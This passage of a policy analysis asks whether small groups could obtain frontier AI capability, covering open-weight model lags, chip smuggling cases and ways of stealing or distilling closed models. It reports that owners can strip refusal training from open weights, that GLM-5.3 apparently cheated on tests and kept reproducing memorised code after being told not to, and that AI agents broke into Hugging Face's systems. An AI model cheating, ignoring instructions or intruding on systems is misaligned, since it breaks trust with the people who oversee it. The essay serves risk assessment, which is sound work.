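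The table also excludes the cost of running the model afterwards. The smaller Qwen model in Scher's comparison was more expensive to use than the larger one it beat, because it used many more tokens per answer. But running costs are also falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, accounting for both the number of tokens models use and the price of each token.

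A cheap model that matches an expensive one on ten tests may still be worse at real work, so the shortest times in the table are probably too short.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers from a small modern language model, and measured how much more compute it took to reach the same result. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the Transformer design itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale.

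They then trained models of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with compute. The advantage was a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a better one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the typical scale of 2023, and estimate that the switch to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352 there. A better balance between model size and amount of data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress in their reconstruction. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they credit to Moore's law over ten years.

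Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers much more than small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while published estimates put the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

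Both sets of experiments were small. The largest Transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained for their scaling comparison had 29 million weights, and their main result depends on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. They also admit that LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning.

Even if the finding is right, the "small" scales in these experiments are far below what the groups in question could afford. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds. At $2.74 per H100-hour, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, around 40 times the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A group with $1 million can already get nearly all the gains that once required a leader's budget, and it can read about them in published papers. The finding would put such a group at more of a disadvantage if the next big improvement only helps at 10²⁶ FLOP or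 more.

Large developers may also be the only ones able to discover such improvements. Tom Davidson, whom Josephson cites, doubts this because researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a lot for an academic, but renting 100 H100s for a month cost only about $200,000 in October 2026. A wealthy group could afford that, though it would still need researchers who knew what to try.

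Better data might help small groups more than better algorithms do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the changes in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the improvement in training text over roughly the same period. On what they call a naive reading of their result, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Some of the best text collections, such as UltraFineWeb, are public, so anyone can use them for free. But most of the expensive tasks that laboratories build for reinforcement learning are not public.

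### Do small developers converge on the leaders?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually fade, even if their budgets keep growing exponentially. Their argument starts from a scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is training compute. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so each successive tenfold increase lowers the loss by a smaller amount.

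"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and increases spending 3.57-fold every year. For both, effective compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year from better chips and another 2.8-fold from better algorithms. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows about 4-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With these numbers, the gap between their models' loss (prediction error) grows to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty, as both approach the lowest achievable loss.

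In the same model, however, the meek developer falls further and further behind in time. It takes a little over 19 years to reach the level that the leader reached in 10. The leader's head start keeps growing even as its advantage in loss shrinks, so the model of Pilz and colleagues and the Meek Models argument contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The disagreement is over whether a small difference in loss still matters.

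A small difference in per-step accuracy could matter a great deal for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson similarly find, in their model, that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers.

The capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also suggests that the gap isn't closing. On that scale, the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. A developer with a fixed amount of compute gains about 0.3 a year from better software, and one with a fixed budget would gain around 0.07 more from cheaper chips. By the paper's rough conversion into time horizons, the leaders' horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year and the fixed-budget developer's about 4-fold. But the software gain could be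 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and at the top of that range the fixed-budget developer would keep pace with the frontier.

The Meek Models argument also assumes that models learn by imitating a fixed body of human text, and the floor follows from that assumption. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise and acquire skills that aren't in the text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for models trained this way. They found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best models on the MMLU-Pro test, but when they compared models by size instead of price, the gap looked constant or even growing. This suggests that the models people can afford to use are catching up with the best models much more than the models they can afford to train.

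Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the leaders' advantage persists. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre now has about five times the computing capacity of the largest in June 2025. This fits Amodei's remark, quoted by Josephson, that companies respond to better efficiency by spending more on training because a more intelligent system is so valuable. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly at longer research tasks during the year, so returns on long tasks haven't obviously flattened. The meek developer's $1,000 bought less time on an H100 in October than in January, contrary to the model's assumption that hardware gets cheaper for everyone every year.

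However, Epoch AI notes in its essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, money for chips may matter less than access to good data, which developers who are behind can sometimes copy. The lag between downloadable models and the best closed ones is a more direct test of how much gets copied.

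The gap may not matter, though, to someone who wants to cause harm. A group that wants help with a pathogen needs a model good enough for that purpose, and that model is no less useful because someone else has a better one. The leaders' advantage protects other people only if the leaders use it for defence, which Pilz and colleagues also expect to work better against hacking than against biological attacks.

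## How much do openly released models already give away?

Nobody needs to train or steal a powerful model if a company gives a similar one away. In 2026, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and Moonshot in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States all published the weights of large models. Moonshot and Mistral did so in the same week of November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Anyone who runs these models pays only for the computing power. Some have licences that restrict their use, but a licence won't stop someone who is already planning a crime.

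As recently as 2024, Kembery wrote in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that putting a model worth billions online for free would be "financial suicide". The leading companies still keep their best models closed, so what a small group can do with free models depends on how far they lag behind the closed ones.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. If Moonshot deleted its model, people with a copy could keep running it on private machines and pass it on.

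This would matter less if outsiders tested models thoroughly before release, but they often test them afterwards. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by 1 October the press was covering Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability. By then, anyone who wanted the file had had at least a month to get it. If GLM-5.3 had been available only through Zhipu's servers, Zhipu could have responded by restricting it for all users.

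A company can't take back a model once it has openly released it, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. Waiting also delays whatever good the model would do.

### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open and closed models is usually measured by the age of the closed model that the best open model matches. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best open model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The estimated lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other measurements.

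| What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
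| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When the open model had to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

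Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model released in April 2026, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But its confidence interval ran from 148 to 159, so it might have been level with much newer models. The data therefore can't rule out a lag of four months, though six is closer to a best guess.

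The lag also looks shorter when measured on the day of a big open release than when averaged over several months. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

The measured lag probably depends most on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, it was about twice as long on those with private questions as on those with public ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests, as Epoch AI suspects. Some of the difference could also come from how the tests are run, since evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often use outside hosting companies for open models, and these companies sometimes run the models badly.

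In one new test, however, two open models matched or beat all five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications that no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. But A Security tested no Anthropic models, and it gave every model the same list of leads and a ready-made system of four agents to work in. Open models may do relatively well when somebody else has organised the work.

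AISI's results fit that explanation, though weakly. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. It also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

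All these figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. If a company waits three months to release a model, the time between a capability first existing and becoming openly available is three months longer than the published lag.

### Is the gap closing?

In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag by Raschka's measure was 93 days.

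Trends like this are fragile because tests become less informative as models improve. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one fixed set across all eras is a mistake. Trailing models can catch up on a test that has become too easy for the leading ones without catching up on anything harder.

The other series disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6–10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four, and on private benchmarks the gap has grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could reach nine months, because Chinese developers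 are losing access to rented chips and American companies are making it harder to train on their models' outputs. A lag of roughly half a year with no clear trend seems the safest reading.

Even a steady lag can't be used to predict when an open model will match today's best closed one, because it is measured only from gaps that have already closed. AISI made this point in July about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April. Four months after those jumps, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one test, which involved attacking the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Barry's longer estimate of GLM-5.3's lag covers a broader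 set of tests, so the model probably caught up on some skills well before others.

### What it takes to run one

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card's memory limits the size of the model, because it has to hold the weights, the model's working memory for the text it is processing, and some overhead. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 for working memory and 2 for overhead, which leaves about 21 for the weights. Weights compressed to 4 bits take up about 0.54 bytes each on average, so the card can hold about 40 billion.

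That calculation assumes a text of about 8,000 tokens. Models that reason at length can produce 20,000, which raises the working memory to about 15 gibibytes and cuts the maximum model size to around 25 billion weights. An agent that works for hours would often need more memory, unless its software keeps trimming the text. Epoch AI also warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so home users may lag further behind than benchmark scores suggest.

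Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. It uses only 55 billion of them for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so a fast system has to keep them all in memory. At 0.54 bytes each, they take up about 594 gigabytes. That would fill nearly 19 gaming cards before counting any working memory, and is about what eight H100s can hold at 80 gigabytes each. At October's rental price of $2.74 per chip-hour, eight H100s cost about $22 an hour, or $16,000 for a month of continuous use.

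A hobbyist can't run the best open models at home at a useful speed, but a small company or a moderately successful gang could rent the hardware or pay a hosting company by the token. AISI put the price of a 100-million-token hacking run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host can cut off a customer, but the customer can then use the same open model through another host or run it on its own servers.

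### Safeguards that the owner can remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but according to AISI, anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily and at far less cost than building the model. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, an altered GLM-5.3 refused less often and could still do most of its normal work.

Openly released models may have few safeguards to remove when it comes to hacking. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

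A tamper-resistant safeguard would have to withstand an owner who can attack it in private as often as they like and needs to succeed only once. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, though it thinks a combination of measures in training, safeguarding, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk. For now, it seems wise to judge an open model by what it could do if its refusals were removed.

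### The dispute over openness

There are good reasons to release models openly. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and no provider can change or retire the model. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety work requires, including work by AISI staff. Anthropic's experiment with weakened refusals was a kind of independent scrutiny that wouldn't have been possible with a closed model.

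Open models also put pressure on the prices that leading AI companies charge. Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Open models therefore spread the use of AI more widely than a few companies might choose to, though they do less to spread the ability to build it.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, argues that openness helps defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls that overstated, arguing that a hospital can't adapt within a week the way a ransomware crew can. Papadatos says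 the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Anthropic also favors caution, at least about GLM-5.3. Both it and Hugging Face have a commercial interest in the debate, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and Hugging Face's business depends on open ones.

### What a malicious group gains

Suppose that in July 2026 a criminal group had GLM-5.2 on rented servers and a few accounts under false names with American AI companies. In August it downloads GLM-5.3. How much better off is the group?

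A small group that switches from an older open model to GLM-5.3 gains some real ability. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

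Compared with using its hosted accounts, running a model on its own machines mostly gives the group more freedom, because no provider can monitor the model or shut it off. The best closed models are stronger. In its assessment, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest American models.

It is less clear that GLM-5.3 would turn beginners into capable attackers. It completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and those took place in simulated networks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model built a working browser attack from known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees, but Anthropic's researchers presumably knew what to ask for and how to judge the result. Help Net Security reports that in a separate test of finding flaws in open-source software,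 code recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Such recall helps against targets that use well-known public code but would help much less against private code. The model also kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had told it not to, so a group that left it unsupervised might not get what it asked for.

Nearly all of these measurements are about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. They can't show whether an open model would help someone make a pathogen, where a single mistaken release could do far more harm.

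The same comparison suggests that some releases are riskier than others. Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been free to download for almost a month, so on general ability it gave a malicious group little that it couldn't already get. Releases that advance the open frontier deserve the most caution, but one company can delay that advance only for a limited time by keeping its model closed. If Moonshot had not released Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo would still have put the open frontier at most 177 days behind in early December, instead of 93. The delay would have been at most 84 days, and less if another open model scored between the two.

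## Could a wealthy individual or small group buy enough chips on the black market?

A group that downloads an open model still needs chips to run it. The largest open models require about eight H100s, which cost less than $300,000 in total and which private buyers in many countries can get legally. There is also a black market in AI chips, through which hundreds of millions of dollars' worth have allegedly reached China. It could in principle supply a billionaire or a gang too, but its known customers are Chinese companies and, according to the FBI, the Chinese government.

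### What is illegal and what is not

Under US export controls, sending advanced AI chips to China requires a licence from the Commerce Department, even if the sender bought them in a third country, but selling them within the United States does not. The computer maker Lenovo unknowingly sold chips to a smuggler in Texas, and told The Wire China that it was a "standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork.

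For more than two years, companies in countries such as Singapore could also buy the chips without a licence, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. An adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects the rule to matter more to firms that want their own chips than to those that rent from an American cloud company.

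Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's newest chips could once get round the controls by renting time on them in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. A new US rule requires data centres abroad to have a licence to give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

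These rules are about China and do little to stop a private group elsewhere. A billionaire in Texas could order thousands of chips for use there without breaking any export rule, whatever the chips were for. The black market is more useful to a group that is in an embargoed country or needs to hide its identity from sellers.

### How the smuggling works

Prosecutors describe much the same method in each large case. A company that looks like an ordinary customer orders chips or servers from a supplier and names a false end user. A shipping firm takes the goods to a country where the sale needs no licence, and then on to China.

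| Case | Amount, according to prosecutors | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper (announced December 2025) | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Supermicro (charges announced March 2026) | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, of which at least $510 million went to China | Willy Sun pleaded guilty; Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027; Steven Chang is a fugitive |
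| Greg Lui (arrested October 2026) | More than $300 million of servers | Charges only |

According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of products from the server maker Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of them reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025. The total that reached China could be anywhere between those two figures. Supermicro faces no charges and says that the three defendants broke its rules.

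The company's compliance staff became suspicious and put some shipments on hold. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how the defendants allegedly got round them, using a "friendly" auditor and false leases to make it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The defendants also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Supermicro's staff counted 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, when the real ones had supposedly left. Before a government inspection that December, a camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. Visual checks can evidently fail even when inspectors visit in person, which is one argument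 for chips that report their own location.

The smuggling in the Gatekeeper case took much less organisation. Hsu's company, Hao Global, had been inactive for a decade and operated from a vacant office, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It had almost no assets, and KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that more than $50 million from China paid for the scheme. Hsu told Lenovo that his first order, of 60 circuit boards with eight H100s each, was for an American customer. The boards reached Hong Kong through Singapore within about two months.

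His next order was for 2,400 chips, and this time federal agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta. The buyers then allegedly began using warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. In May 2025, agents acting on a tip removed the chips from one of these warehouses. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and someone on their side wired a $1 million ransom to what turned out to be a government account. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China in all.

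The charges against Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, involve paperwork naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that his company received over $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping firms. In an older case, the Justice Department says three people used a Thai company's name to order 750 servers for about $170 million. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that another front company, Janford Realtor in Florida, allegedly passed on "hundreds" of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal.

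Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison on one of his charges, but in June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips, according to Clough (2026), *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

### How many chips, and at what price

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number that reached China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000.

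The court cases fit a number well above the bottom of that range. At $35,000 per chip, roughly what Lui paid, $510 million would buy about 14,500 H100s and $2.5 billion about 71,000. Some of the Supermicro servers held newer and more expensive chips, so the actual chip counts are probably lower. But prosecutors find only some of the smuggling. Grunewald told The Wire China that quite a lot of people smuggle opportunistically, including legitimate traders who notice how profitable it is.

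A company's purchases alone can't show whether it diverted chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, and the US government has blacklisted it on suspicion of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting any. If a fifth of those chips had gone to China, they would be worth more than the chips in the Gatekeeper and Lui cases combined.

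Legal sales may now be larger than the black market. US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics, which cites licensing data from a congressional committee. Many of these companies can now get H200s legally, though they would still need a smuggler to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The court records mostly show what smugglers paid their suppliers rather than black-market prices. Hsu paid Lenovo about $23,000 per chip for circuit boards that still had to go into servers. NDTV Profit reports that Lui allegedly bought 27 complete servers with H100s for about $7.6 million. At the standard eight chips per server, that would be 216 chips at about $35,000 each. Buyers in China pay more. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that servers with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, were selling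 there for about 50% more than in the United States.

### What the money buys

In 90 days, a small group with Lui's 27 servers could do about a thirtieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the 216 H100s in those servers would perform about 7 × 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.

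| H100s | Cost at $35,000 each | FLOP in 90 days | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $280,000 | 2.5 × 10²² | Enough memory for one copy of Amazon's Ergo |
| 216 | $7.6 million | 7 × 10²³ | A thirtieth of GPT-4's training |
| 6,400 | $225 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4's training |
| 100,000 | $3.5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | The largest data centre of September 2024 |

A billionaire could afford the third row even at a 50% premium, or about $340 million. The quantity isn't unrealistic either. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips through a shell company, although most of them never left the country.

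Buying the chips would be a poor use of the money, though. Renting 6,400 H100s for 90 days at October's price of $2.74 an hour would cost about $38 million, a sixth as much as buying them. A group that repeated GPT-4's training with modern methods would get a better model than GPT-4, but probably a worse one than those it could download for free.

Owning the chips makes more sense for running models, since the owner can use them for years and no cloud company can monitor the work or cut off access. A model the size of Ergo fits on eight H100s, so 6,400 H100s could hold 800 copies, each working on several tasks at once. Even Lui's 27 servers could hold one copy each.

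### Who has actually bought them

None of these cases involves a gang, sect or private individual who wanted a large cluster for themselves. Hsu's first customer was a company in Shenzhen. The second was a Hong Kong logistics firm that, according to The Wire China, appears to be controlled by a Chinese data-centre supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the Supermicro servers went through a Thai firm to the technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies this. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official says Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government.

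The small groups in these cases were middlemen. Hsu obtained several hundred chips with a shell company, false paperwork and other people's money, which is some evidence that a small group could get them. It is weaker evidence that such a group could use them, because his customers were part of an industry that already had data centres, engineers and reasons to buy a lot of hardware.

The court records show no criminal cluster, but that isn't very reassuring, because these investigations were looking for exports to China. A wealthy group that bought a few hundred chips in its own country and kept them there would commit no export crime, so there would be nothing to prosecute. Still, no such group is publicly known to have assembled thousands of chips, legally or otherwise.

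### Could a small group hide a cluster?

Electricity is probably the hardest thing to hide. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes. Lui's 27 servers would need about 270 kilowatts, which a small factory might use. A cluster of 6,400 chips would need 8 megawatts, or perhaps 10 with cooling, as much as about 8,000 homes. The group would have to ask a power company for a connection of that size or run its own generators. Almost all of the electricity would leave the building as heat.

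But 10 megawatts is only about 1% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre. Many ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines use that much, so a group wouldn't need to hide the building if it had a believable explanation for it. Satellite images can show large cooling units, but not which model is running inside. A power company's records would help investigators who were already suspicious, but might not raise suspicion on their own.

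Repairs are more of a problem for training a model than for running one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and that faulty chips or their memory caused more than half of them. At the same rate, 6,400 chips would have about three interruptions a day. In a large training run, one failed chip can stop all the others, so someone has to diagnose these interruptions, though many need only a restart. If a group runs separate copies of a finished model on its servers, a failure in one server leaves the rest working.

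A group also needs people who can build and maintain the cluster, and any of them might talk. The group chat that Gong allegedly used to direct the relabelling had 20 to 30 members, and the seizure in New Jersey began with a tip. If a hidden cluster needed 30 people who knew what it was, and each had a 2% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year would be about 45%. With three people, it would be about 6%. A few servers are therefore much easier to keep secret than a few thousand chips, even ignoring their electricity use.

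### Are smuggled data centres impractical?

Nvidia has said repeatedly that chip smuggling doesn't work. A spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because data centres are complicated and Nvidia doesn't support or repair restricted products. After the Supermicro charges, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board", AP reported.

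If that were generally true, it would be hard to explain why Chinese buyers kept paying. They sent over $50 million to one shell company in Texas. If the Supermicro allegations are right, they also took more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers within weeks, and these were complete, factory-built machines rather than loose chips. In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed US official, that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips it wasn't allowed to have. Nvidia also has an interest in playing the problem down, since it has opposed a bill that would require location checks on its chips.

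Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, is more careful in the same Wire China article. He thinks schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the hundred thousand to a million chips needed for frontier development, but could still supply research institutes or military users who need smaller clusters. His view fits the numbers better than Nvidia's claim does.

Nvidia's argument is stronger when applied to a small group. A Chinese technology company can put smuggled servers next to legal ones in a building it already has, and its own engineers can replace the parts that fail. A small group would have to find the building, power and engineers as well as the chips. The need for spare parts alone wouldn't stop it, since keeping 5% extra for a cluster of 6,400 chips would cost about $11 million. It would be harder to find dozens of skilled people willing to work on the project and keep it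 secret.

The argument mostly fails for one or a few servers. A single server needs no special network, a local electrician can arrange the power, and one competent engineer can keep it running. If it breaks, the group can buy another.

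## How could someone obtain a restricted model illegally?

A group with one or two servers can run most open models, but the strongest models are closed, and their owners decide who may use them. "Stealing a model" can mean at least four ways of getting around their restrictions, and each yields something different.

| What someone takes | What they end up with | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
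| The weights | The finished model, to run, alter and pass on | Nothing to the copy itself |
| Training secrets | Knowledge of how to build a model or a data centre, but no model | Go to court, or wait for the secrets to go out of date |
| Use of the hosted model | The model's answers, for as long as the access lasts | Cut off the access |
| Answers for training another model (distillation) | A separate model, usually weaker, that the taker controls | Ban the accounts, but not recall the answers |

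Copying weights or trade secrets without permission is usually a crime, but distillation may not be, since it mainly breaks the provider's terms of use. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

### Copying the weights

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because a stolen copy, like an open release, cannot be recalled. The standard work on protecting them is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should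 stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
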